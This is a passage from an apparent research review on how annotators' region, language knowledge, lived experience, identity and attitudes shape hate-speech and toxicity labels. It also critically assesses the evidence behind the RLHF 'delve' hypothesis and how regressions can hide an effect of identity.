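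The paper also reports that regions disagreed most about comments mentioning groups such as Muslims or transgender people. Davani and colleagues took a majority vote in each of the eight regions and calculated the standard deviation of the votes. It averaged 0.47 for these comments and 0.41 for a selection of other comments that had divided earlier annotators. If the votes were yes or no, deciding each one by coin toss would give an average of 0.46. In some of their examples, four regions called a comment offensive and four did not. With about three people per region, though, one person could often change a region's vote. These splits may reflect real cultural differences, but they could equally well be noise.

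The choice of participants and comments may have made the differences between countries look smaller than they are. All the participants read English well and belonged to online survey panels, so the Egyptians and Brazilians may have had more in common with Americans than other people in their countries do. The comments came from existing English datasets and probably contained little about local politics or divisions such as caste. Differences could be larger for texts in local languages about local events. Davani and colleagues do not treat any region's labels as more correct than another's, which makes sense for a question about what people find offensive.

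### Native speakers with local knowledge

A balanced international panel is not possible for many languages. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) built hate speech datasets in 15 African languages and found that the usual crowdsourcing websites had no annotators for these languages. They trained native speakers who knew the local culture and appointed another native speaker in each language to check the work.

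Muhammad and colleagues argue that without such people, platforms leave large hate campaigns against minorities alone and delete harmless posts because a keyword appears out of context. The Hausa word *aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. When the researchers collected Hausa tweets using words that could be abusive, most were neutral. An outsider relying on a dictionary could mislabel such tweets, and so could a Nigerian from a region where people use the words differently. Asking annotators what they know is therefore better than relying on their nationality.

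Local knowledge also affected which tweets entered the datasets. Native speakers supplied search terms, and social media influencers asked their followers for more. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected all the tweets by hand. These methods reduce the problem of practitioners searching only for insults they already know.

These are good reasons to expect better labels, but Muhammad and colleagues did not have outsiders label the same tweets, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. High agreement may reflect a shared understanding of the language, but the annotators had also received the same training and detailed guidelines. In seven of the 15 languages, the whole dataset depends on three native speakers, who can correct each other's misreadings but are too few to represent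 the range of opinion among millions of speakers.

### Did raters' English make chatbots say "delve"?

Annotators' English could also influence the text that chatbots write. Developers pay people to compare a model's responses, then train the model to produce the kind that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve" became much more common in scientific abstracts. One explanation, which the journalist Alex Hern popularised in the Guardian in 2024, is that companies had hired many raters in African countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is more common in formal English, and that models learned the raters' preferences.

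If this is what happened, the raters preferred a word that is normal in their own variety of the language and seemed odd only to readers elsewhere, so their preference was not an error.

The explanation holds only if raters prefer responses with these words, speakers of particular varieties have a stronger preference for them, and training passes that preference on to the model. The evidence is mostly about RLHF in general. Juzek and Ward, in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found no sign that model architecture or training data caused the overuse, but their comparisons of models were consistent with RLHF playing a role.

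Juzek and Ward also asked people to choose between scientific abstracts with and without the overused words. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them. The result seemed to come from the items that led with "delve". The researchers suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI and distrusted it, which would not have been true of the people who rated early chatbots. They also think that forcing ChatGPT to use certain words was a poor way to produce the abstracts. They concluded that they would need more participants to say whether RLHF was responsible for the overuse.

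In a follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward imitated the human feedback process and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain overused words. This strengthens the case that human feedback contributes to the overuse, but it is not evidence that any particular variety of English is responsible.

"Delve" could have spread for several reasons even if every rater had been American. Raters everywhere may reward words that sound scholarly, especially if they have to compare long answers quickly. Practitioners may have encouraged a formal style through their instructions or through the sample answers they wrote for the model to imitate. Later models may also have learned to use the word often from text that earlier chatbots produced.

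A direct test would have people from Nigeria, Kenya, India, Britain and the United States choose between texts that differ only in such words. It would need enough people in each country to separate national habits from personal taste, and participants who did not associate the words with AI. Researchers could then train copies of one model on each country's choices and compare how often each copy uses the words. If the hypothesis is right, the other overused words, such as "intricate" and "underscore", should also be unusually common in the raters' varieties of English. If only "delve" fits, the match could be a coincidence. To connect the results to ChatGPT, researchers would need OpenAI's records of where its raters lived and which responses they chose.

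## Expertise, community membership and whose judgement should count

Annotators can be well placed to judge a text because they have trained expertise, as a lawyer or linguist does, or because they have lived experience, such as having lived among the people who wrote the text or faced the kind of abuse it contains. Demographic membership means only that an annotator shares a recorded trait, such as race or gender, with the people the text is about. Practitioners often recruit by demographic membership in the hope of getting lived experience, because it is easier to ask people their race than to find out what they know.

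Papers that mention "experts" often leave unclear which of these they mean. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on building machine learning systems. Many never defined expertise, and few sought knowledge from outside formal education and professional certification. Researchers have used "expert" for people with lived experience, for people who had learned to edit Wikipedia, and for existing reference labels whose annotators nobody had described. (The review searched only paper titles, so it missed papers that used experts without advertising it.)

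### Activists and crowdworkers

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016), who now publishes as Zeerak Talat, had feminist and anti-racist activists label tweets for racism and sexism, and had crowdworkers label the same tweets. The crowdworkers labelled more tweets as hate speech than the activists did. When the crowdworkers all agreed, their labels matched the activists' fairly well, so Waseem suggested saving the activists' time by giving them mainly the tweets that crowdworkers disagreed about.

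Classifiers trained on the activists' labels also performed better than those trained on the crowdworkers' labels. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) cites this as a case where lived experience improved a model. But a classifier can score higher because its training labels are more consistent, even if they are no more accurate.

Being an expert activist also did not mean belonging to the groups under attack. The tweets come from the collection that Bender and Friedman used as their worked example, and its experts were mostly women and mostly white. Most of them could draw on their own experience when judging sexism, but probably not when judging racism against Black Americans. Opposing racism does not make someone familiar with AAE either, and a classifier trained on expert labels also showed the dialect bias described earlier.

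### Tweets by gang-involved youth in Chicago

A project at Columbia University separated lived experience from training and race. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, had four people label 1,851 tweets that contained images, posted by young people connected to a Chicago gang member. Two were African Americans from Chicago, a community member and an outreach worker, whom a local violence prevention organisation had chosen for their knowledge of the area's language and gangs. The researchers deliberately gave them no definitions of the labels. The other two were social work students, one African American and one White. Their long training included the history of the gangs' rivalries, a week of observing Twitter accounts, and feedback on 100 practice posts.

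| Share of tweets given each label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Local annotator 1 | Local annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss (grief, death or imprisonment) | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

The two students and two local annotators mostly agreed about loss and substance use. For aggression, the students' labels conflicted with the local annotators' on 19% of tweets, and in about 95% of these cases the local annotators saw aggression and the students did not. Both students used the aggression label much less often than either local annotator, so the African American student read the tweets differently from the local annotators even though she shared their race.

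Interviews with the local annotators explained some of the differences. In one image they noticed whether a person was "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows allegiance, or "throwing down" the sign, which shows contempt. One annotator labelled a photo of a handmade card as loss because she recognised it as the kind that people make in prison, which an outsider would miss.

Hand gestures also show a flaw in sending experts only the items that other annotators dispute. The students and local annotators disagreed about aggression in 42% of the tweets that showed a gesture, but gestures did not make the students disagree with each other. The students missed the same meaning, so hiring more of them would probably not have helped. Patton and colleagues found a more promising method. After training on as few as 50 tweets, a simple model predicted from the contents of the images where students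 and local annotators would disagree. Its F1 score was about 0.55, compared with about 0.25 for a baseline. A practitioner could send the tweets it flags to local annotators first.

The study had no independent record of what the posters meant, so it cannot establish that the local annotators were right and the students wrong. Some of the gap may come from different stakes. Patton and colleagues point out that a missed threat could be fatal to someone the local annotators knew, while the students may have been reluctant to reinforce a stereotype of young Black people as violent. The local annotators also disagreed with each other about aggression on 13.4% of tweets, and they admitted that they sometimes chose the wrong label by accident. With two people in each group, personal habits could account for part of the difference.

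Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, describe related work in which two formerly gang-involved young men, one Black and one Latino, interpreted tweets and corrected social work students' readings. One tweet included the words "aint kill yo mans", which an outsider could take to mean a real killing. The young men recognised a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk, so without other signs of conflict the tweet should not count as aggression. Another user wrote of being "Jay Smokin", which looks like a harmless remark about marijuana. But Jay was a rival whom the user had allegedly killed, and naming the drug after him was an insult and a boast.

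At first the young men did not regard what they knew as expertise and left essential details out of their explanations. The researchers had them work through tweets with people who did not know the area, which showed them what needed explaining. Some of this knowledge could then be taught. A student later worked out that a tweet with a clapping-hands emoji was a warning not to get caught without a gun, although neither young man had interpreted that tweet. (The paper does not report whether they agreed with the student.)

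The young men's interpretations also helped the team build a program that identifies nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in these tweets. It was 89.8% accurate, compared with 81.5% for an existing Twitter tool. Some or all of the gain may have come from building the program on tweets from the same community, which any team could have done. Frey and colleagues also found that the two men sometimes interpreted a tweet differently, and doubted that every post has one right reading.

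### Disagreement within communities about reclaimed slurs

Slurs that members of a targeted group have reclaimed as a sign of solidarity or pride are a difficult test for in-group annotation. One might expect group members to agree on the acceptable use of their own word, if they agree on anything. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, using the n-word, the f-word for gay men, and the b-word for women.

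They recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for researchers in the field. Of the 54 people who completed a screening survey, 21 finished the task. Each chose a slur that their own community had reclaimed and labelled 100 posts containing it. Each slur had six to nine annotators. The posts did not show who had written them, so annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would want it reported if the author did not.

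The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance and can be read in the same way as kappa.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it if the author is a group member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

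All of these figures are low, but the −0.06 may be misleading. If every annotator independently wanted to report 95% of posts by outsiders, any two annotators would agree on about 90% of posts and alpha would still be close to 0. Something like this may have happened with the n-word, since few people would defend an outsider's use of it. The low agreement on reclaimed use is harder to explain this way, because all the annotators gave the same answer for only 3–7% of posts, and that answer was nearly always that the word was not being reclaimed.

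Some disagreement came from missing context. One annotator took a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreement was about who counts as a member. A trans interviewee thought gay men who are not trans had reclaimed the f-word, and so regarded it as another group's word. A practitioner who recruited "LGBTQ annotators" would have counted this person as in-group.

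Chance and colleagues conclude that membership of a community is not enough to produce a reliable answer key. The results support this, but they do not show whether in-group annotators are better than outsiders, because no outsiders labelled the posts. Outsiders might have agreed more often or less often, or misread more of the reclaimed uses. The participants were also an unusual sample. Most were interested in AI research, some spoke English as a second language, and none received training.

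The study also suggests that the author's identity can matter more than the annotator's. For the n-word, the average gap between Perspective API's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.42 when they imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. A system that took authors' identities into account might do better, but Chance and colleagues oppose predicting those identities because this would support surveillance.

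### Arguments for recruiting by identity

Some argue that members of a community understand texts that outsiders misread. Denton and colleagues liken lived experience to a doctor's knowledge of medical images. They note that women face more sexual harassment online than men, and that among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely to identify it as such. They add that relevant experience does not always correspond to demographic group, and cite Waseem's activists and Patton and colleagues' local annotators as examples.

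Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, distinguish offence, which depends on the reader, from hate, which depends on stereotypes that exist in a culture whether or not a particular reader objects to them. On this view, the claim that "women need to be protected" is sexist even if no annotator minds it, and an annotator who misses the stereotype has made a mistake. They draw on standpoint theory, the philosophical view that people's social position affects what they can know. They conclude that annotators are largely competent only within their own experience, and that no guidelines can make up for a lack of it. They recommend recruiting people with the relevant experience or, failing that, letting annotators say when they don't have it.

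Part of their evidence is weak. They cite Larimore and colleagues (2021) as showing that White annotators were much less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. But that study did not look at Black annotators separately, and a difference between two groups' labels does not show which group is right. Patton and colleagues' interviews are better evidence of competence, because the local annotators could explain what the students missed. Frey and colleagues' experience suggests that training can supply some of this knowledge, though Patton and colleagues' students still missed the gestures after being trained.

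The results on reclaimed slurs also fit poorly with this view. Cercas Curry and colleagues attribute individuals' disagreements to how much a text offends them. Chance and colleagues' annotators, however, disagreed about whether a slur was derogatory, a question about meaning. Cercas Curry and colleagues could reply that the posts lacked context, or that the annotators had the wrong kind of experience. They concede that practitioners probably can't recruit people with the right experience for every item, or even know what that experience would be.

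A separate argument is that people whom a system may harm should have a say in how it works. Denton and colleagues suggest choosing annotators by asking which communities a model will affect most, and which could suffer most if they were left out of the pool. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) discuss perspectivism, the position that disagreement between annotators can be information worth keeping. They object to majority voting partly because it gives everyone equal weight even though a model's decisions do not affect everyone equally. They also argue that it matters to hear people from different backgrounds even if they often agree.

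This second argument does not depend on in-group annotators giving different or better labels. If a large study found no difference between Black and White annotators, it would weaken the argument that in-group annotators know more, but not the argument that they should have a say. However, annotators have little say if they only label posts after other people have chosen the posts, the question and how the model will be used. Fleisig and colleagues point to participatory projects in which people outside the research team also help define the problem and evaluate the result.

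### Objections to recruiting by identity

Recruiting by identity can leave a few people representing millions. Suvarna and colleagues, for example, treated the average of three in-group ratings as the correct score for each post. Such an average could be unstable. Agreement between individuals in the reclaimed-slur study was 0.20, and at that level the averages of two separate panels of three would correlate at only about 0.43. Raising the correlation to 0.8 would take about 16 annotators per panel. Agreement may be higher on posts without slurs, but practitioners should measure it before treating three people's average as the group's view.

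Large in-group panels would also increase the burden on group members of reading abuse about themselves. If a group makes up 2% of an annotator pool but has to supply half the ratings, each member must rate 49 times as many posts as each outsider. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) report in *CrowdWorkSheets* that workers often can't tell in advance that a job contains disturbing material, and that many have to sign agreements that prevent them from discussing it, even to get support. Studies they cite put median pay on Mechanical Turk at roughly $2 an hour. By contrast, Chance and colleagues gave annotators about two weeks, encouraged breaks, let people withdraw at any time and paid each person who finished $45. Fleisig and colleagues consider the burden especially hard to justify if the group doesn't get a better service in return.

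Recruiting by identity also raises privacy problems, because practitioners have to ask annotators about themselves and the most useful details are often the most sensitive. Chance and colleagues asked about race, pronouns and sexuality. In Patton and colleagues' project, the relevant experience included close knowledge of gangs, which could expose an annotator to retaliation or police attention if it became public. Fleisig and colleagues suggest collecting less data and letting communities keep control of the data they provide, as some Indigenous groups do, though less detailed records would make it harder for other researchers to check whether identity had affected the labels.

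The last risk is mistaking identity for competence. The African American student in Chicago and the trans interviewee both belonged to a broadly relevant group but lacked, or disclaimed, the specific experience that the task required. Trained experts can also be the wrong choice. Díaz and colleagues cite Aroyo and Welty's finding that, when asked to label what a text said, medical experts were more likely than other people to wrongly mark it as stating a medical relationship, because they already knew the relationship was real.

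These objections apply more to choosing people by demographic category than to choosing them for what they know. A practitioner can ask a local organisation to nominate people, as Patton and colleagues did, or test candidates on the meaning of particular words and gestures, though a test only suits questions with right answers. A practitioner who uses specialised rater pools like those of Goyal and colleagues selects for identity alone unless they add such a test.

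### Opinions, rules and the people who write them

Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven". A medical task needs people with medical training, while a community setting its own norms should hear from all its members. Röttger and colleagues distinguish between descriptive and prescriptive annotation, which offers a more specific way to decide when identity should matter.

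In descriptive annotation, as in a survey, annotators' identity matters because they stand for a larger population. The practitioner has to decide which population that is and recruit enough people from it. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. *Annotators with Attitudes* came close to this in one part of the study, which had 641 annotators but only 15 posts. Combining the labels by majority vote defeats the purpose, since it hides the range of opinion that the annotation was meant to record.

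In prescriptive annotation, all annotators apply the same rule, so ideally the labels don't depend on who the annotators are. Denton and colleagues accept that a practitioner may want annotators to set aside their lived experience, for example when the labels have to follow a platform's policy. Disagreement then means someone made a mistake or the rule is unclear. Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving the choice between prescriptive and descriptive annotation open, because the resulting labels represent neither a range of views nor one consistent view.

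Their experiment showed that a detailed rule can greatly reduce disagreement. Pairs of annotators who followed the detailed guidelines agreed on 94% of labels. The experiment did not compare demographic groups, but such high agreement leaves little room for a large difference between groups on those tweets.

Reclaimed slurs show the limits of annotation rules. A company could tell annotators to flag every post that contains the n-word. Annotators would agree almost perfectly, but every reclaimed use would be removed. It could tell them to flag the word only when an outsider uses it, but they usually can't see who the author is. Or it could tell them to flag only derogatory uses, but that would leave the decision to the annotators, who often disagreed about what was derogatory in Chance and colleagues' study. A more detailed definition would produce more agreement, but whoever wrote it would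 have to choose some community members' views over others'.

Röttger and colleagues recognise this danger and warn that guidelines can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing them. They also see an advantage in written rules, which anyone can read and dispute. A majority vote among anonymous crowdworkers also sets a standard, but an unwritten one that is much harder to challenge. For the same reason, Fleisig and colleagues want practitioners to state openly which disagreements they will accept as legitimate.

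Even a clear rule leaves room for annotators' own judgement. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) in which people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. A practitioner who asks annotators only about the features and then applies the code automatically will therefore find more violations than the annotators would have. Annotators also have to understand a rule as its writer meant it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people construct reference labels, notes that a dataset's documentation often has to convey this meaning by itself, particularly when the dataset's creators are unavailable. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work.

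Most projects don't keep the records needed to check how a rule works in practice. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators usually don't note which guideline led them to a label. The paper found only one earlier method that required this, in a 2023 study of antisemitism, and proposes recording the guidelines used for every item. With such records, a practitioner could see whether Black and White annotators disagreed because they applied different clauses or because they read the same clause differently. If they applied different clauses, the practitioner might only need to say which takes priority. If they read one clause differently, its writer would have to choose a reading, and could first ask the people the clause affects.

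## Attitudes and experiences behind the group labels

When practitioners record anything personal about annotators, they usually choose traits that are easy to ask about, such as age and gender. If Black annotators find a racist joke more offensive than White annotators do, the reason may be what they have experienced or believe about racism, though not all Black annotators hold those beliefs and some White annotators do. Several research teams have therefore asked annotators directly about their attitudes and experiences. The answers often predict labels better than race or gender does, but race and gender still matter because they help shape what people experience and believe.

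### Beliefs about race

The most detailed evidence comes from the two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In one, 641 Americans rated five anti-Black posts, five posts in AAE and five posts that contained swearing. They then answered questions on seven scales, most of them from earlier psychology research. On the scale for racist beliefs, for example, they rated how far they agreed that "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States."

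The researchers reported correlations for the attitude scales but used a different statistic, Cohen's d, for race and gender. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. On the anti-Black posts, Black participants gave an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5 and White participants 3.59, a d of 0.30. The formula for converting d to a correlation is

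r = d / √(d² + 1/(pq))

where p and q are the two groups' shares of the sample. About 13% of participants were Black, so r is 0.30 / √(0.09 + 8.84), or about 0.10. The table uses the same conversion for gender.

| Characteristic | Correlation with ratings of anti-Black posts as offensive | Correlation with ratings of anti-Black posts as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
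| Support for freedom of offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative (compared with liberal) | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Woman (compared with man) | about 0.16 | about 0.17 |
| Black (compared with White) | about 0.10 | Not significant |

Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings and race for about 1%, as measured by the squared correlations.

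The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated. The correlation for race is low partly because the sample had few Black participants. With equal numbers of Black and White participants, the same d of 0.30 would give a correlation of 0.15. White participants in the study also leaned liberal, so the gap between Black and White Americans overall could be wider.

The scale for racist beliefs also resembles the posts. One post was a claim that anti-Black racism is not a big deal, and one of the scale's statements was that discrimination is no longer a problem. Another post was a question about why there is no white history month, and the scale included a complaint that the media show minorities too much respect. Someone who agrees with these statements already partly agrees with the posts, and people seldom find their own opinions offensive. Participants also rated the posts before they answered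 the scales, so some may have adjusted their answers to match their ratings. The correlation of −0.51 therefore partly reflects how similarly people answer similar questions.

The other study was closer to ordinary annotation. Its 173 annotators rated 571 posts from existing datasets, and each post went to two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators. To save time, the researchers asked only one question from each attitude scale. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Conservatism no longer significantly affected ratings of anti-Black posts, and neither race nor gender significantly affected ratings of any kind of post. But only about 35 of the annotators were Black, so the study could easily have missed a racial gap as small as the one among the 641 participants.

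### Opposite reactions to racism and swearing

Among the 641 participants, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did but rated swearing as more offensive. Ratings of how offensive swearing was had a correlation of 0.17 with conservatism, 0.25 with traditionalism (measured by how much people valued things like obedience and respect for elders), and 0.11 with the belief that there is one correct way to use English.

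If a dataset contains both racist posts and harmless swearing, conservatives and liberals could give the same average rating even though they disagree about both kinds of post, because their differences can cancel out. Adding more conservatives to the annotator pool would probably produce more "toxic" labels on swearing and fewer on racism.

Attitudes had less effect on the ratings of AAE posts. In the 15-post study, none of the scales correlated significantly with how offensive participants found these posts. People with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call them racist (a correlation of 0.09). In the 571-post study, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. Some of those posts contained swearing or slurs, so the result may partly reflect conservatives' dislike of vulgar language. The largest difference was for AAE posts with the reclaimed form of the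 n-word, which conservatives rated as much more racist than liberals did.

In October 2021, the researchers compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high for racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17), but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056). On AAE posts, the scores matched White annotators' ratings slightly better than Black annotators', but this difference was not significant either.

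The researchers suggest that Perspective underestimated the toxicity of anti-Black posts, much as annotators with racist beliefs did. The correlations can't show this, because they measure whether Perspective ranked the posts in the same order as the annotators, not whether its scores were too low. Annotators who rejected racist beliefs may have given nearly all the anti-Black posts high ratings, which would leave little variation for Perspective's scores to match.

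This comparison is now mainly of historical interest because Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw updated the model without version numbers, and that researchers will be unable to reproduce results that depend on it after the closure.

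### Experience of harassment

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 Americans to each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They also asked whether participants had seen similar comments before and whether they had been the target of any. The table gives the odds of rating a comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other recorded characteristics constant.

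| Participant | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ | Not LGBTQ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of similar comments | Has not | 1.48 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Belongs to a racial or ethnic minority | Does not | 1.13 |
| Has seen similar comments | Has not | 0.78 |

An odds ratio of 1.48 means that if people who have never been a target of abuse call 30% of comments toxic, otherwise similar people who have been a target call about 39% toxic. By the same calculation, if people who have never seen toxic comments call 30% toxic, those who have seen them would call 25% toxic. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathise with other victims, while people who have only watched abuse get used to it or compare each comment with worse ones. The survey did not test either explanation.

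The questions about experience came after the labelling task and referred to "comments similar to the ones you reviewed". A person who had just judged 20 comments to be harmless would have less reason to report having been the target of similar ones. So the ratings and the reported experiences may have influenced each other.

The regression had no separate baseline for each annotator, but this matters less than in the original POPQUORN analysis because Kumar and colleagues modelled how many comments each participant rated as toxic and allowed for extra variation in these counts. The sample was also very large. The results for LGBTQ participants and for targets of abuse would be significant even if the true standard errors were four times as large, but the result for racial minorities would not.

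General opinions about online abuse made less difference. The odds for people who thought toxic comments were "very frequently" a problem were only 1.13 times those for people who thought they were not a problem. Participants also distinguished to some extent between finding a comment toxic and wanting it removed. About 30% would not have removed any comment, including some who had rated at least one "extremely toxic".

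Kumar and colleagues then tested whether a filter should adapt to individuals or to demographic groups. They used Perspective's scores to predict which comments each participant would not want to see. A single cut-off for everyone was right 37% of the time. Separate cut-offs for each age group, the most useful demographic, raised this to 44%, and a cut-off for each participant raised it to 68%.

The 68% is weaker evidence than it appears that individual preferences matter more than demographics, because the baseline is low. The researchers chose the single cut-off to balance two kinds of error, and their published figures imply that it flagged almost every comment, although participants objected to only about a third. A filter that flagged nothing would have been right about two-thirds of the time, nearly as often as the personal cut-offs. The researchers also appear to have tested each personal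 cut-off on the same 20 comments they used to choose it, which would overstate its accuracy on new comments.

### Attitudes to women and equality

In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, 43 people in the United Kingdom relabelled 1,600 posts from two existing datasets. They also answered questions about authoritarianism, social dominance (the belief that some groups should rank above others) and hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that feminism has unfairly disadvantaged men.

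Annotators who scored high on social dominance or neosexism had about a fifth of the odds of calling a post sexist compared with moderate scorers. Those who scored high on authoritarianism had nearly 14 times the odds. The researchers link the authoritarianism result to "benevolent" sexism, traditional attitudes that seem to favour women but confine them to certain roles. People with these attitudes might be quick to object to insults against women.

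These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the authoritarianism odds ratio runs from about 2 to 90, and annotators with *very* high scores did not differ significantly from moderate ones. The regression divided fewer than 45 people into five levels of authoritarianism and three levels of each of the other attitudes, so one or two unusual people could strongly affect the results.

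The annotators also agreed barely more than chance on which posts were sexist (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02), so the attitude scores may mostly reflect how readily people chose the "sexist" label. Some annotators may have been careless, and the researchers acknowledge that Mechanical Turk workers can give unreliable answers on sensitive topics.

### Attitudes in three larger datasets

In addition to POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues analysed three larger sets of ratings with the same kind of model.

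One of the datasets was Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of social media comments. The analysis used ratings by 1,385 people. No annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but the combination of age and political ideology did. Older people gave lower hate speech ratings than younger people among the most conservative annotators, but higher ratings among the most liberal. These opposite patterns could cancel out in a comparison by age alone.

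Annotators of D3CODE, the international dataset, completed a questionnaire about six moral values, including Care, which concerns protecting other people from emotional and physical harm. Maurer and colleagues split the annotators into two halves, and Care was the only annotator characteristic that had a clear effect by itself in both.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) had already examined moral values in the ratings behind D3CODE. People who scored one point above their country's average for Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. The researchers conclude that an individual's own values matter more than their country's average values, but this is doubtful because the estimated effect of a country's average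 Care score was about twice as large, at 0.27 points. That estimate was not significant (p = 0.087), which is unsurprising with only 21 countries.

For the third dataset, Maurer and colleagues used three random subsets of the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected. Only two annotator characteristics had clear effects by themselves in all three subsets: whether the annotator was willing to see the comment, and whether they thought it should be allowed online. Maurer and colleagues suggest that attitudes to particular items may explain more of the variation in labels than broad demographics do.

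However, these two questions nearly repeat the toxicity question. The survey asked participants how toxic they found a comment and, while the comment was still on the screen, whether they would want to see that type of comment and whether it should be allowed online. Someone who calls a comment extremely toxic is likely to want it removed too. The answers do sometimes differ, since many participants called comments toxic but would not remove them. But a practitioner can't use these questions to choose annotators, because nobody can answer them without reading and judging the comment.

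### How controlling for attitudes can hide an effect of identity

Researchers often put demographics and attitudes in the same regression to see which matters more. The result can be misleading if demographics influence attitudes. Suppose that the influences run in this order:

identity → experience → attitudes → label

Identity may affect an annotator's labels through experience and attitudes, which would then be mediators. For example, LGBTQ people may be more likely than others to face abuse online. That experience may make them take abuse more seriously, which may lead them to label more comments toxic.

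Here is an example with invented numbers, in which 100 LGBTQ annotators and 100 others judge the same comment.

| | LGBTQ annotators | Other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Have faced abuse online | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Call the comment toxic, among those who have faced abuse | 70% | 70% |
| Call the comment toxic, among those who have not | 30% | 30% |
| Call the comment toxic, overall | 54% | 38% |

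A regression that controls for experience compares LGBTQ annotators with other annotators who match them on whether they have faced abuse. It shows no effect of being LGBTQ. Yet replacing the other annotators with the LGBTQ annotators would raise the share of "toxic" labels by 16 percentage points. The regression shows only that identity has no effect apart from its effect on experience.

Something similar would happen with the data from *Annotators with Attitudes*. Black participants scored lower on the scale for racist beliefs than White participants (a correlation of −0.19), and people with lower scores rated anti-Black posts as more offensive (−0.51). Multiplying the two correlations gives 0.10, about the same as the whole correlation between race and the ratings. A regression that included both race and racist beliefs would therefore find almost no effect of race. But Black participants'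 ratings would still be 0.26 points higher on average. (The researchers avoided this problem by reporting race and beliefs separately.)

The multiplication shows that if race affected ratings only through beliefs, one would expect a coefficient of zero for race. This doesn't prove that race affects ratings through beliefs, because other causes could produce the same correlations.

Several of the other results have the same ambiguity:

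- **LGBTQ participants:** Kumar and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.64 already excludes any effect that works through having been a target of abuse. If LGBTQ participants were targets more often, as earlier surveys suggest, leaving that experience out of the regression would probably raise the figure.
- **Comments people want removed:** Whatever makes an annotator find a comment toxic probably also makes them want it removed. Including the removal answer in a regression therefore leaves little for race, gender or sexuality to explain, so the lack of clear demographic effects in Maurer and colleagues' analysis of the Kumar data is weak evidence that demographics don't matter.
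- **Men and women labelling sexism:** In the study of 43 annotators, men had about three times the odds of calling a post sexist that women with the same attitude scores had, before the correction for multiple tests made the difference non-significant. The paper has no comparison without the attitude scores, so it is unclear whether men or women called more posts sexist overall.

Leaving out every other variable doesn't solve the problem either. If the LGBTQ annotators in a pool are younger than the others, and young people call more comments toxic, part of the difference between the groups is due to age. Being LGBTQ doesn't make anyone younger, so age is a confounder here rather than a mediator. Researchers should control for confounders, but they have to identify them using what they know about the world, because confounders and mediators can produce the same correlations.

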